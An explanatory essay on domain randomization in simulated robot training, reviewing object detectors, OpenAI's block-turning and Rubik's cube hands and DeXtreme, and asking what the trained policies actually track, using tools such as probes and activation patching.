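# Randomized Cameras, Lighting and Sensor Noise in Robot Training, and What They Show About What Policies Track

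## Randomized simulation and three claims about what a policy tracks

Domain randomization trains robot controllers and their vision systems in simulation. Engineers write a simulator that randomly varies the cameras, lighting, surface textures and sensor noise, and sometimes the weights and friction, rather than building one simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. A controller that works across these variations often works on the real robot too, even when its training included no real images. Roboticists call the learned controller a policy. It is a function that turns observations, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into actions.

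*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists domain randomization among the most widely used ways of moving policies from simulation to hardware. It is less clear why it works. A policy that keeps working under an unfamiliar camera may have inferred where the objects are, or it may be responding to some feature of the images that happened to stay the same through all the random changes. Both explanations predict the same success rate on most tests. Even a policy that does infer where the objects are could pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended.

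### Why robots learn in simulation

Trial and error on hardware is slow and can break things. Simulated robots can fail safely, and a modern simulator runs thousands of them at once on graphics processors. Simulation is much faster even when a policy learns by copying demonstrations. In *Robust visual sim-to-real transfer for robotic manipulation*, Garcia, Strudel and colleagues (2023) generated 2,000 simulated demonstrations of a block-stacking task in minutes, while collecting 150 on the real arm took them about four and a half hours.

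The price is the reality gap, the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. Part of it lies in the physics, since simulators simplify contact, friction and motors. Another part lies in perception. Many simulators model an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, and they add sensor noise of fixed variance where real noise depends on the scene and is correlated over time. Aljalbout and colleagues separate this from the performance gap, which concerns one particular policy π:

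G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

where J is the total reward the policy can expect in each environment. A policy can have a small performance gap although the simulator remains quite unlike the world, provided that the policy is insensitive to the differences. Domain randomization relies on exactly this.

Without randomized simulation, transfer to a real robot can fail completely. Garcia and colleagues trained policies for seven tasks, including stacking, sweeping and straightening a rope, and ran each policy 20 times on a real arm. When the training images varied only through two-dimensional edits, such as shifts in brightness and hue, every run failed. When the simulator also randomized surface textures, lighting, object colours and camera placement, the policies succeeded in 16 to 20 of the 20 runs on every task.

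### State, nuisance and observation

Let s stand for the state of the world: where the objects are, how the robot's joints are bent, how fast everything is moving. Let n stand for the nuisance variables, such as camera placement, lighting, surface texture and sensor noise. The policy receives neither directly. It receives an observation

o = f(s, n)

and f, the observation channel, covers everything between the world and the policy's input. Some of the state comes through almost untouched, as with proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint positions and velocities. The position of a block on the table does not. It belongs to the latent state, the facts that matter to the task and that the policy must infer. Aljalbout and colleagues use much the same model, and Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it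 as o = h(x), with x for the physical state. Writing n out separately shows what the randomization varies.

In reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward, the simulator computes that reward from s. It might pay 1 whenever the block's centre lies within 2 cm of a mark, and 0 otherwise. No image enters the calculation. Training then looks for the policy that maximizes

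E over n [ E [ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ] ]

where a_t is the action at time t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Two images of the same state under different lamps call for the same action, so training rewards a policy for treating them alike.

A nuisance variable such as n doesn't change what the robot should do, but the policy may still need to account for it to read the image correctly. If the camera moves 5 cm to the left, the block appears in a different part of the picture. A policy that must reach for the block has to work out the displacement, perhaps from the table's edges, or its reach will be off.

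The reward is one example of privileged information, which is true simulator state that engineers use during training but the deployed policy never receives. The simulator can also label each image with the correct object position. Engineers can train a critic, a second network that estimates future reward and is needed only during training. The critic can take the full state as input while the policy sees only pixels. In distillation, engineers train a teacher policy on the full state and then train a student to copy its actions from ordinary observations. All of these methods make training depend on s, but the finished policy may or may not contain anything that corresponds to s, since the reward is not one of its inputs and only determines how training adjusts its weights.

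*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) divides domain randomization into visual randomization and dynamics randomization, which covers masses, friction, joint damping and motor gains. Dynamics randomization changes how a state and an action produce the next state, but leaves f unchanged. The right action usually depends on these physical parameters. A slippery block needs a firmer grip, for example, so a policy with memory can gain by estimating friction from how the block has moved. Knowing the colour of a lamp brings no comparable gain once the block's position is known. Evidence that a policy adapts to changed physics is therefore weak evidence about how it handles changed appearance. Sensor delay is a partial exception to this division, because it belongs to the observation channel but the right action for a moving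 object depends on how old the picture is.

### An object detector trained on false colours

By 2017, Sadeghi and Levine had already flown a quadrotor with a policy trained in varied simulated scenes, and other groups had varied friction and action delays in simulation. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) applied this approach to a task that needs precision, finding an object on a table from a single camera image. They also stated the hypothesis that has guided the field since, that with enough variability in simulation, the real world may look to the model like one more variation.

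Their simulator randomized every training image, with no attempt at realism. It gave each surface, including the target object, a random plain colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. It varied the number, position and shininess of the lights, added random noise, and put between 0 and 10 distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) on the table. It placed the camera at random within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm, turned it by up to 0.1 radians and scaled its field of view by up to 5 per cent. The table's height stayed fixed, which made the problem effectively two-dimensional. A convolutional network then learned to output the object's coordinates by minimizing the squared distance to the true position.

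Tobin and colleagues trained a detector for each of eight geometric shapes and tested the detectors on 480 real webcam photographs. The average error in locating objects was about 1.5 cm on the photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. Using two of the most accurate detectors, a Fetch robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Leaving out parts of the randomization showed which parts mattered. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly when the simulator used fewer than 1,000 distinct textures. Removing the image noise had little effect. A detector trained without distractors was accurate to 1.5 cm when the target stood alone, but with distractors present its error rose to 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. This is probably because a network that never sees more than one object on the table in training can locate the target perfectly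 by finding whatever is not table, and nothing in training penalizes it for doing so. Fixing the camera during training raised the error from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, but this is weak evidence about tolerance to a moving camera, because the real camera stood still in all 480 photographs.

The detector was trained on position labels, and ordinary motion-planning software turned its coordinates into a grasp, so the detector itself was not a policy. The system represented position explicitly because its builders designed it to. The result therefore shows that randomization can make a state estimate transfer to real images, but not that randomization causes a network to form such an estimate without position labels. The same limit applies to OpenAI's block-turning hand and its separate pose estimator, a network trained on labelled images to output an object's position and orientation.

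### Which cues randomization removes

Suppose a robot must reach for a red ball on the left or right side of a table, with one other object on the opposite side. In the original simulator, the other object is always a blue cube. The tabletop happens to be dark in 45 of the 50 scenes with the ball on the left and in 5 of the 50 with the ball on the right. A policy could do well in these scenes by following any of three rules: reach for the round object, reach for the red object, or reach left when the table is dark.

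Now the engineers randomize the scene. The table, lighting and camera vary independently of where the ball lies, and the other object can be any shape except round and any colour except red. The table rule drops to chance, because the table's shade used to carry about 0.53 bits of information about the ball's side and now carries none. The other two rules still succeed every time, and even a million more scenes of the same kind would not distinguish them.

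| Rule | Original simulator | Scene randomized | Both objects' colours randomized too | Test: blue ball, red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the round object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach for the red object | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Reach left if the table is dark | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the fourth column, each object's colour is drawn independently from the same five colours, and the colour rule guesses when both objects are red or neither is. This is the only column in which training counts against the colour rule. Small changes to the ball's hue would not have had this effect, because a slightly orange ball is still the reddest object on the table.

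In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) state that shortcuts arise when the factors that determine the correct action, u, and the remaining factors, v, are not independent in the training data, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). Adding variation in v does not prevent shortcuts if v still depends on u. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera viewpoints in a simulated data set from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero. They also ran an experiment with a real arm and two cameras, in which each camera was initially paired with one object. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both cameras raised success on the swapped pairings from 0.2 to 0.75.

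In practice, training sets often hold the target's colour nearly constant. Garcia and colleagues limited hue changes to a twentieth of the colour circle because their tasks required telling a red cube from a green one, and larger shifts made the cubes indistinguishable. Colour was therefore part of the task rather than a shortcut. In a pose-estimation task, Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, kept the target within 10 per cent of its real colour. Their network had to use the object's shape to estimate its orientation, but it could have located the object largely by colour. Tobin and colleagues randomized the target's colour completely, leaving only its shape and size to identify it.

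When several cues survive, training favours some over others. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a toy case in which a network trained to tell stars from moons learned where in the picture each appeared. Nothing in the training images distinguished that rule from the intended one, which was shape. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues measured which cues networks favour. Colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly in their training images, and their test images recombined these features so that each cue implied a different answer. Three kinds of network followed colour almost every time. Scimeca and colleagues attribute this to simplicity, since far more settings of a network's weights implement a simple cue than a complicated one. Experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) also found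 networks over-relying on a readily available feature at the expense of a more predictive one. These results concern image classifiers, and applying them to robot policies is an inference, but they give no reason to expect a policy to favour the round-object rule in the example.

### Robustness, use of state, and aim

Statements about what a randomized policy "understands" tend to run together three claims of increasing strength.

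The robustness claim is that a policy still performs well when the nuisance variables change. It is tested on held-out scenes and applies only to the changes in those scenes. The stacking policy of Garcia and colleagues succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with a patterned cloth on the table and in 11 of 20 after the cameras moved. New scenes drawn from the training simulator are a weak test because they still contain every cue that randomization left intact. Tests of pixel-trained Fetch and Jaco arms on changed scenes are more demanding.

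The state-use claim is that the policy represents latent state, such as the block's position, and that this representation guides its actions. Success rates alone cannot establish this. Researchers usually test it by combining probes with interventions on the network's activations, the numbers its internal layers produce while it runs.

The aim claim is that the policy selects actions because of the state of the world they bring about. "Aim" here means that behaviour adjusts toward one outcome across varied circumstances, including those where the usual movement no longer produces it. The term doesn't imply experience or intention. The test of the claim is a situation where candidate goals require different actions.

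A stronger claim here is one that needs more evidence, and it does not necessarily imply the weaker ones. A policy might use the block's position faithfully under familiar cameras and misjudge it under a new one, which would support state use and count against broad robustness. A policy that follows the colour rule from the table example does compute where the ball is during training, and a probe would find that position in its activations in every training scene. But the red object and the round object are the same object throughout training, so only a scene with a blue ball and a red cube shows which one the policy tracks.

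### Decodable and used

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a given variable from a network's internal activations. The simplest probe is a weighted sum. If h is the list of activations, training adjusts the weights w to bring w · h close to, for example, the block's horizontal position. If the probe predicts the position accurately on new scenes, the position is decodable.

A policy may not use the block's position even if a probe can read it from the activations. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, one equal to the block's position x in centimetres and one equal to the camera's height c, and a final layer computes the arm's movement as 0.5x + 0c. A probe can read the camera height without error, but raising c from 60 to 90 does not change the movement. Real networks have thousands of activations and many ways to carry information that later layers ignore. Some of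 that information remains only because it was in the image and nothing in training favoured discarding it. A sufficiently flexible probe can also infer a quantity itself from other information in the activations, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe as much as the network.

Language researchers met this problem first. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that a model's task had not required, and its remedy is to remove the property from the activations and measure what happens to behaviour. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks this test into four steps, which can also be applied to a reaching policy. The first is to check that the block's position can be decoded. The second is to remove the directions in activation space that encode it and see whether the arm reaches less accurately.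 The third is to remove the same amount of random information and confirm that this does less damage, since any intervention on a network may hurt its performance. The fourth is to put the position back explicitly and see whether accuracy returns.

In activation patching, researchers run the policy on a scene with the block on the left and then on one with the block on the right, and copy the part of the activations that encodes position from the first run into the second. If the arm now reaches left, the copied part was enough to redirect it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removal tests the effect of losing the information, while patching tests whether the information the probe found is sufficient to produce the behaviour.

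Robots add the difficulty that a small intervention on a policy's activations can compound over an episode. The intervention changes the policy's action, the action changes the world, and the changed world produces the next activations. Jeong and colleagues therefore define probing for robots as predicting a physical quantity after a candidate sequence of actions, and steering as shifting the activations so that the quantity moves in a chosen direction. In a pretrained model that maps images and written instructions to actions, linear versions of both performed competitively with more flexible nonlinear ones.

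Information can be decodable from a policy's activations but have very little effect on its actions. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied four policies that take written instructions, and changed the object named in the instruction without changing the scene. Linear probes recovered the newly named object from the activations with high accuracy, but in simulation the policies still went for the original object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of trials, and for the new one in at most 13 per cent.

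The experiment is also a simple aim test, because following the instruction and doing what the scene usually calls for would lead the policy to different objects. Such tests also require that the policy's abilities stay intact. Garcia and colleagues report a pushing trial in which the cube turned by 90 degrees, a state absent from training. The gripper then lost contact with the cube and continued to the target mark without it. The policy may have reproduced a movement without having any aim concerning the cube, or it may have no longer been able to locate the cube. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to establish whether the policy still registered the cube's position while the gripper moved away.

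## OpenAI's block-turning hand and its separate pose estimator

In OpenAI's 2018 robot hand system, one network works out an object's position from camera images and passes it to a second network as numbers. Finding out whether a policy registers where an object is usually takes a probe, but this design makes one unnecessary. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained both networks in simulation and ran them on a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand whose motors pull on tendons. The task is to turn a block on the palm to a target orientation. When the block comes within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, the system sets a new target. A trial ends if the block falls, if the hand fails to reach a target within 80 seconds, or after 50 successes.

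### From camera images to joint movements

Three colour cameras stand about half a metre from the hand. The pose estimator, a convolutional network, takes one image from each and outputs seven numbers, three for the block's position and four for its orientation (a quaternion, a common way of writing a 3D rotation). The control policy receives the block's position, the positions of the five fingertips, and the rotation still needed to bring the block to its target, but not the images. About 12 times a second, it selects one of 11 possible angle changes for each of 20 joint commands, which a conventional motor controller carries out.

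Sixteen motion-capture cameras tracked LED markers on the fingertips in every trial, including those that Andrychowicz and colleagues label "vision". In the trials they label "state", motion capture also tracked markers on the block, replacing the pose estimator.

The team first trained the policy by reinforcement learning, without images. The policy received simulator data on where the block and fingertips were, with noise added. The critic received the same quantities without noise, along with joint angles and velocities that the policy lacked. Training took about 50 hours and used the equivalent of 100 years of experience. Without randomization, the policy reached the same performance in simulation after about 3 years of experience. Andrychowicz and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the varied physics.

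They then ran the finished policy in the simulator until they had one million states, each with the block's true pose attached. For each training batch they rendered 64 states with a new random appearance and adjusted the estimator to reduce

L = mean over the batch of ‖ŷ − y‖²

where y is the true position and orientation after normalization and ŷ is the network's output. Because the states came from the policy's own behaviour, the images showed the block among the fingers much as it would appear in use. To widen the coverage, the team gave the block a quarter turn before rendering in 40 per cent of cases and shifted it slightly in another 40 per cent.

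### What the simulator varied, and the sensors it left out

The rendered images varied in much the same ways as those of Tobin and colleagues. Four to six lights stood at random positions above the scene, the robot took on random colours, contrast ranged from 50 to 150 per cent of normal, and every pixel received noise. But two ranges were narrow. The cameras moved by no more than 1.5 mm and turned by up to 3 degrees, whereas Tobin and colleagues had moved theirs by several centimetres. The hue of the block's faces stayed within 1 per cent of its measured value. A cube has the same outline after a quarter turn, so only the appearance of its faces distinguishes one orientation from another, and the pose estimator could legitimately use their colour. A cage enclosed the real hand, and the team found that a white background and wiping the block between trials helped.

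The policy received numbers instead of images, so it needed a different kind of randomization. The simulator added Gaussian noise to the policy's inputs, drawing part of the noise once per episode and the rest at every step. The standard deviations were as follows.

| Measurement | Fixed for the episode | Redrawn at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Fingertip positions | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| Block position | 5 mm | 1 mm |
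| Block orientation | 0.1 rad | 0.1 rad |

A policy with memory can average out noise that changes at every step. If the block hardly moves over ten readings, averaging them cuts orientation noise of 0.1 radians to about 0.03. Averaging doesn't reduce an offset that lasts the whole episode, which resembles the error of a badly calibrated camera. To handle that offset, the policy has to hold the block in a way that tolerates a 5 mm error or detect the offset from how the block responds to the fingers.

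The simulator also imitated motion-capture errors. It misplaced the virtual markers by a few millimetres, sometimes froze a fingertip reading for a second, and kept reporting the last reading whenever another finger or the block came too close to a marker.

The Shadow hand has touch sensors and joint-angle sensors, but Andrychowicz and colleagues withheld both from the policy. The touch sensor measures the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip. That pressure rises with contact force, but it also depends on air pressure, temperature and the shape of the contact. A simulator can easily report whether two bodies touch, but reproducing this sensor's readings would be very difficult. The joint-angle sensors were noisy and hard to calibrate, so only the low-level motor controller used them. Some of the system's robustness therefore comes from its designers' choice of inputs,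 since the policy cannot have learned to ignore misleading touch readings that it never received.

### Estimation errors and ten-trial medians

On new images from Unity, the renderer used in training, the estimator's average error was 2.71 degrees and 3.12 mm. On images from a renderer not used in training, the errors rose only to 3.23 degrees and 3.71 mm. On 992 real samples of three photographs each, they were 5.01 degrees and 9.27 mm. Some of the error on real images comes from the motion capture system that supplied the "true" pose, which was affected by occlusion, delay and imperfectly placed markers. Andrychowicz and colleagues say the estimator's error on real images exceeded the noise in the policy's training, but for rotation the two were close, since the training noise was 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees.

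On the real hand, the team ran each policy ten times and counted consecutive successes.

| Randomization in the policy's training | Source of block pose | Median | Mean | Trials, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Motion capture | 13 | 18.8 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| All except observation noise | Motion capture | 8.5 | 15.1 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| All except physics | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
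| All except unmodelled effects | Motion capture | 2 | 3.5 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| None | Motion capture | 0 | 1.1 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All | Cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 | 46, 28, 26, 15, 13, 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 |
| All except observation noise | Cameras | 3.5 | 5.9 | 20, 12, 11, 6, 5, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 |

Results vary widely within a row. The same fully randomized policy reached the cap of 50 in one trial, and in another it dropped the block or got stuck after a single success. The medians therefore call for caution, and comparing individual trials gives a better idea of what the data support. When each of the ten fully randomized trials with motion capture is compared with each of the ten trials without any randomization, the randomized policy does better in 94 of the 100 pairings, counting ties as half, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

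The evidence on observation noise is much weaker. With motion capture, training without the noise lowered the median from 13 to 8.5, but the policy trained with noise did better in only 53.5 of the 100 pairings, barely more than half. With the cameras, the median fell from 11.5 to 3.5, and the policy trained with noise did better in 73.5 pairings. A standard rank test on those twenty trials gives a p-value of about 0.08. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that motion capture is very accurate and the estimator is not, so training with noisy readings should help more with the cameras. This is plausible, but ten trials per policy are too few to settle it.

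The real trials also can't separate cameras from motion capture, which did better in 56.5 of the 100 pairings. The simulated results are clearer because the team ran 100 trials for each condition. The median was 50 with the exact state and 33 with the estimator. On the real hand, locking one wrist joint made a larger difference than the choice of sensor. A policy trained with the joint locked reached a median of 28.5 with motion capture, although the team took the measurements at different times and repaired the robot in between.

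The "unmodelled effects" group in the table combines the marker faults described above with motor slack, delayed actions and random pushes on the block. Removing the group did nearly as much damage as removing all randomization, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that damage came from the marker faults.

### Why the estimator computes pose

As with Tobin and colleagues' detector, randomization very probably helped the estimator work on real photographs, but it learned to infer the block's pose because the training labels gave that pose. If the labels had given a lamp's position instead, training on the same images would presumably have produced a lamp detector.

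The reward trained only the policy, which was finished before the pose estimator's training began, and no error signal from a dropped block reached the estimator. The hand's success therefore does not show that reinforcement learning leads a policy to estimate the world's state without being trained to. Testing that would require training a policy on pixels, with reward as its only learning signal and no pose labels, then checking what its activations encode and what they control.

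Because the estimator and policy are separate, "robustness" is also ambiguous here. The estimator removes most of the effect of lighting and surface colour, and the policy tolerates the errors that remain. Someone watching the robot turn a block under a new lamp could not tell whether the estimate had stayed accurate or the policy had tolerated a worse one. Andrychowicz and colleagues could distinguish the two by comparing the estimator's seven numbers with motion capture.

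The policy had to infer some of the physics itself, using its memory, because its inputs did not include the block's velocity, weight or friction. It did not need to learn anything about cameras or light.

### The goal as an input, and a reward from true rotation

The policy received its target as an external input, expressed as the rotation the block still needed. Andrychowicz and colleagues accidentally left out the block's current orientation as a separate input, but found that this made little difference because the relative rotation conveys it indirectly.

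The simulator computed the reward at each step as

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

where d_t is the angle between the block's true orientation and the target before the action, and d_{t+1} is the angle after it. Reaching a target added 5, and dropping the block cost 20. If discounting is ignored, the intermediate angles cancel. A block that starts 90 degrees (1.57 radians) from its target and ends 0.4 radians from it earns 1.17 by whatever route it takes, plus the bonus of 5.

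This reward contained no observation noise, so the rotation the policy received differed in every episode from the rotation that earned reward. The difference was too small to force the policy to track the block itself rather than the reading. With noise of about 0.1 radians and a tolerance of 0.4, a policy that drove the reading toward zero would nearly always bring the real block close enough to earn the bonus. To find out which one the policy tracked, an experimenter would have to make the reading wrong by more than the tolerance while leaving some other evidence of the true orientation, such as how the fingertips rested against the block. None of the reported trials did this.

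The goal input supports a modest claim that the policy adjusted its behaviour toward a specified outcome from many starting positions. After each success the system supplied a new target, and the same policy had to produce a different sequence of finger movements to reach it. But this shows little about which outcome a policy would pursue if its designers had left the goal implicit in the reward. In this system the designers supplied the goal explicitly, as four numbers, and the randomized lighting and sensor noise played no part in specifying it.

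### DeXtreme

Four years later, *DeXtreme* (Handa, Allshire and colleagues, 2022) kept the estimator separate from the policy but replaced most of the equipment. The NVIDIA team used an Allegro Hand, which has four fingers and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand. It used no motion capture. Three ordinary colour cameras tracked the cube, and the policy received joint angles from the motors' position encoders instead of tracked fingertip positions.

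Their estimator uses a network to find the cube in each image and then locate its eight corners. Since the cube's dimensions are known, a standard geometric calculation gives its pose relative to each camera. The program discards any camera whose computed pose disagrees with the detected corners, and combines the rest by triangulation. The team trained the network on five million rendered images, with the virtual camera placed anywhere in a shell 30 cm thick around the hand. The estimator still worked after the team rearranged the real cameras, because the geometric calculation accounts for their new positions. In contrast, the 2018 network had learned to map images directly to pose for one camera arrangement.

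The labels were again true simulator state, here the corner positions and outline of the cube. The team also had to choose visual cues that stayed reliable under real lighting. When they removed the letters from the cube's faces and relied on colour, the network confused faces because yellow could look white on camera under some lighting. The finished estimator had an average error of 5.3 degrees on simulated test images. Handa and colleagues could not measure its error on real images because they did not use markers.

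OpenAI trained the policy with automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of each random parameter as long as the policy keeps succeeding. By the end of training, the simulator could withhold a new pose reading with a probability of up to 0.47 at each step, and could refresh the reading only once every six steps. It also replaced the pose with a random one in up to 30 per cent of steps, because the real estimator's output sometimes jumped when fingers hid the cube. The reward still came from the cube's true rotation in the simulator, and the policy still received the target as an input.

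Handa and colleagues ran ten trials on each of three days. Their best policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 consecutive successes, with medians of 14, 20.5 and 12. Policies trained with hand-set ranges averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10. OpenAI's camera-based system averaged 15.2, with a median of 11.5, but OpenAI stopped counting at 50 successes. One DeXtreme trial reached 112. Capping the DeXtreme trials at 50 lowers the mean to 23.1 on the day with the best median. The hands, cubes and sets of targets all differed, so the higher scores are evidence of a better system overall and can't be credited to any one change in the randomization.

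The estimator supplied the policy's input and also determined when a target counted as reached, so a noisy reading might register a success as the cube swung past its target. The team ran trials in which the cube had to stay within tolerance for ten consecutive frames, and the daily averages were 21.0, 20.1 and 16.6. Part of the fall is probably due to the policy, which had never trained to hold a cube still and also did worse at this in simulation. The test makes brief errors an unlikely explanation for most successes, but it would not detect a steady error because the same estimator scored every frame.

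Two of the team's informal observations bear on what the policies tracked. Policies trained with automatic randomization tended to enclose the cube in the fingers, hiding its letters from every camera. In the simulator, false readings arrived at random whether or not the fingers covered the cube, so training gave the policy no reason to keep the letters visible. A policy trained on the images themselves would have done worse when it hid them. The team also found that policies trained with identical randomization but different random seeds performed quite differently on the real hand. They suspect there is a "null space" of policies that perform about equally well in simulation but differently outside it. If so, even very wide randomization left several possible solutions, and success in simulation gave no way to choose among them.

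### Designs since DeXtreme

Separate pose estimators remain in use. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) used the pretrained DeXtreme detector with a single camera above an inexpensive LEAP hand. The policy trained in half an hour on two graphics processors and made between 1 and 27 consecutive rotations over ten trials, with a median of 3.5. *ISyHand* (2025) took its training method from DeXtreme and its cube pose from FoundationPose, a ready-made tracker that uses colour and depth. Its results list tracking failures separately from dropped and stuck cubes. *SERNF* (2026) again used a network that finds points on the cube, trained with random camera positions, lighting and textures, and smoothed the resulting pose before passing it to the policy.

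The estimator can work without cameras. In *Dextrous Tactile In-Hand Manipulation Using a Modular Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2023), the policy received the cube's true state during training, and in testing a separate filter estimated that state from the hand's position and torque sensors. The system needed to estimate the cube's orientation because the task was to turn the cube to a specified one. Continuous turning about one axis is less demanding, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a policy trained only on simulated cylinders that rotated dozens of real objects using proprioception alone.

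A robot hand can turn a cube without a learned policy. *In-Hand Cube Reconfiguration* (2023) combined a soft hand with a few fixed movements and a simple planner, and reported better performance than a much more complex system built on deep learning and accurate simulation. The soft fingers absorb errors that a stiffer hand would have to sense and correct.

The larger change has been toward training a student policy by distillation, which the *Foundation-Model Era* survey calls nearly universal for robot hands. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) used a single depth camera to turn objects with new and complicated shapes, including with the hand facing downward, in a median time of close to seven seconds. This kind of student is trained to match the teacher's actions rather than pose labels, so it must track the object's state only as far as that state changes what the teacher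 does. It can confuse two orientations without penalty if both call for the same finger movement. The student also may not output a pose estimate that can be compared with motion capture, in which case an experimenter who wants to know what it has inferred has to examine the network's activations.

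## The Rubik's cube hand and what its memory encodes

OpenAI's second robot hand system, announced in October 2019, turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes the system and examines what the trained policy's memory encoded about its surroundings. The system again used the Shadow hand and kept the pose estimator separate from the policy, which received no images. Neither the policy's inputs nor its training labels gave the cube's size or weight, the strength of gravity or the friction on the fingers. If the memory contains such facts, the policy must have inferred them from how the cube and the fingers moved.

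An existing program, the Kociemba solver, computed the moves that would solve the cube. The policy then carried out two kinds of subgoal: a flip, which brings a different face to the top, and a quarter turn of the top face. As with the block, it received each target as an input. Its memory was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, which updates a list of internal numbers at every step and carries them forward to the next. Training took several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

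### Automatic domain randomization

In 2018 the team chose the range of each random parameter by hand. Automatic domain randomization, which DeXtreme later adopted, adjusts the ranges during training. Each parameter λ_i, such as cube size or friction, is drawn uniformly between a lower bound φ_i^L and an upper bound φ_i^H. For the policy, both bounds start at a value calibrated to the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

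1. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper bound. Draw all the other parameters from their current ranges.
2. Run the policy in that environment and record its number of successes.
3. After collecting 240 results for the same bound, average them.
4. If the average is at least 20 successes, move the bound outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, move the bound inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it where it is.

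About half of the simulated runs test a bound in this way, and the rest draw every parameter at random. The policy trains on both.

The parameters are on an abstract scale that the simulator converts into physical units. For the cube's size the conversion is

size = (default size) × e^(0.15λ)

so one outward step makes the largest cube about 0.3 per cent larger. Raising the upper bound from 0 to 1 allows cubes 16 per cent larger than the default. That takes at least 50 steps, and therefore at least 12,000 runs at that bound alone.

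Akkaya and colleagues summarize the overall breadth of the ranges by their entropy per parameter:

H = (1/d) Σ ln(φ_i^H − φ_i^L)

where d is the number of parameters. Two ranges of width 0.5 and 4 give (−0.69 + 1.39)/2, or about 0.35 nats per dimension, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Two ranges that are both 1.41 wide give the same figure, so the entropy does not show which parameters vary a lot. Nor does a wide range guarantee that the policy copes with every combination inside it, since the algorithm pushes only one parameter to its bound at a time.

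To test the method, the team returned to the block-turning task and trained two policies for nearly 14 days each, using the same simulator and network. On the real hand, the policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 2.7 consecutive rotations, with a median of 1, while the policy trained with automatic ranges averaged 13.3, with a median of 11.5. This gap could not have been predicted from their results in the manually randomized simulator, where they averaged 42.5 and 40.5 rotations, respectively. A longer and larger run with automatic ranges reached a mean of 32 and a median of 42 on the real hand.

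The team used the same algorithm for the pose estimator, widening a range when more than 70 per cent of the estimates met accuracy targets and narrowing it when fewer than 30 per cent did. Automation made little difference here, as the estimator's average orientation error on real images was 7.8 degrees with hand-set ranges and 7.5 degrees with automatic ones. Randomization itself was necessary, because an estimator trained without it had an error of 4 degrees on simulated images but 129 degrees on real ones. That is no better than guessing, since two random orientations differ by about 126 degrees on average.

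### Success on the real cube

Each trial began with a solved cube, and the hand had to scramble it with a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. This is as hard as solving a cube that needs the same moves in reverse, and it means people don't have to set up each scramble correctly. The team ran ten trials per policy and counted completed subgoals up to a limit of 50.

| Training of the policy | Source of face angles | Mean | Median | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
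|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months ("XL") | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months ("XXL") | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| The same "XXL" policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

In all of these trials, the cameras supplied the cube's position and orientation. A modified Giiker cube, a commercial toy with a Bluetooth transmitter and an angle sensor behind each face, usually measured how far each face had turned. The sensors' average error was about 6 degrees.

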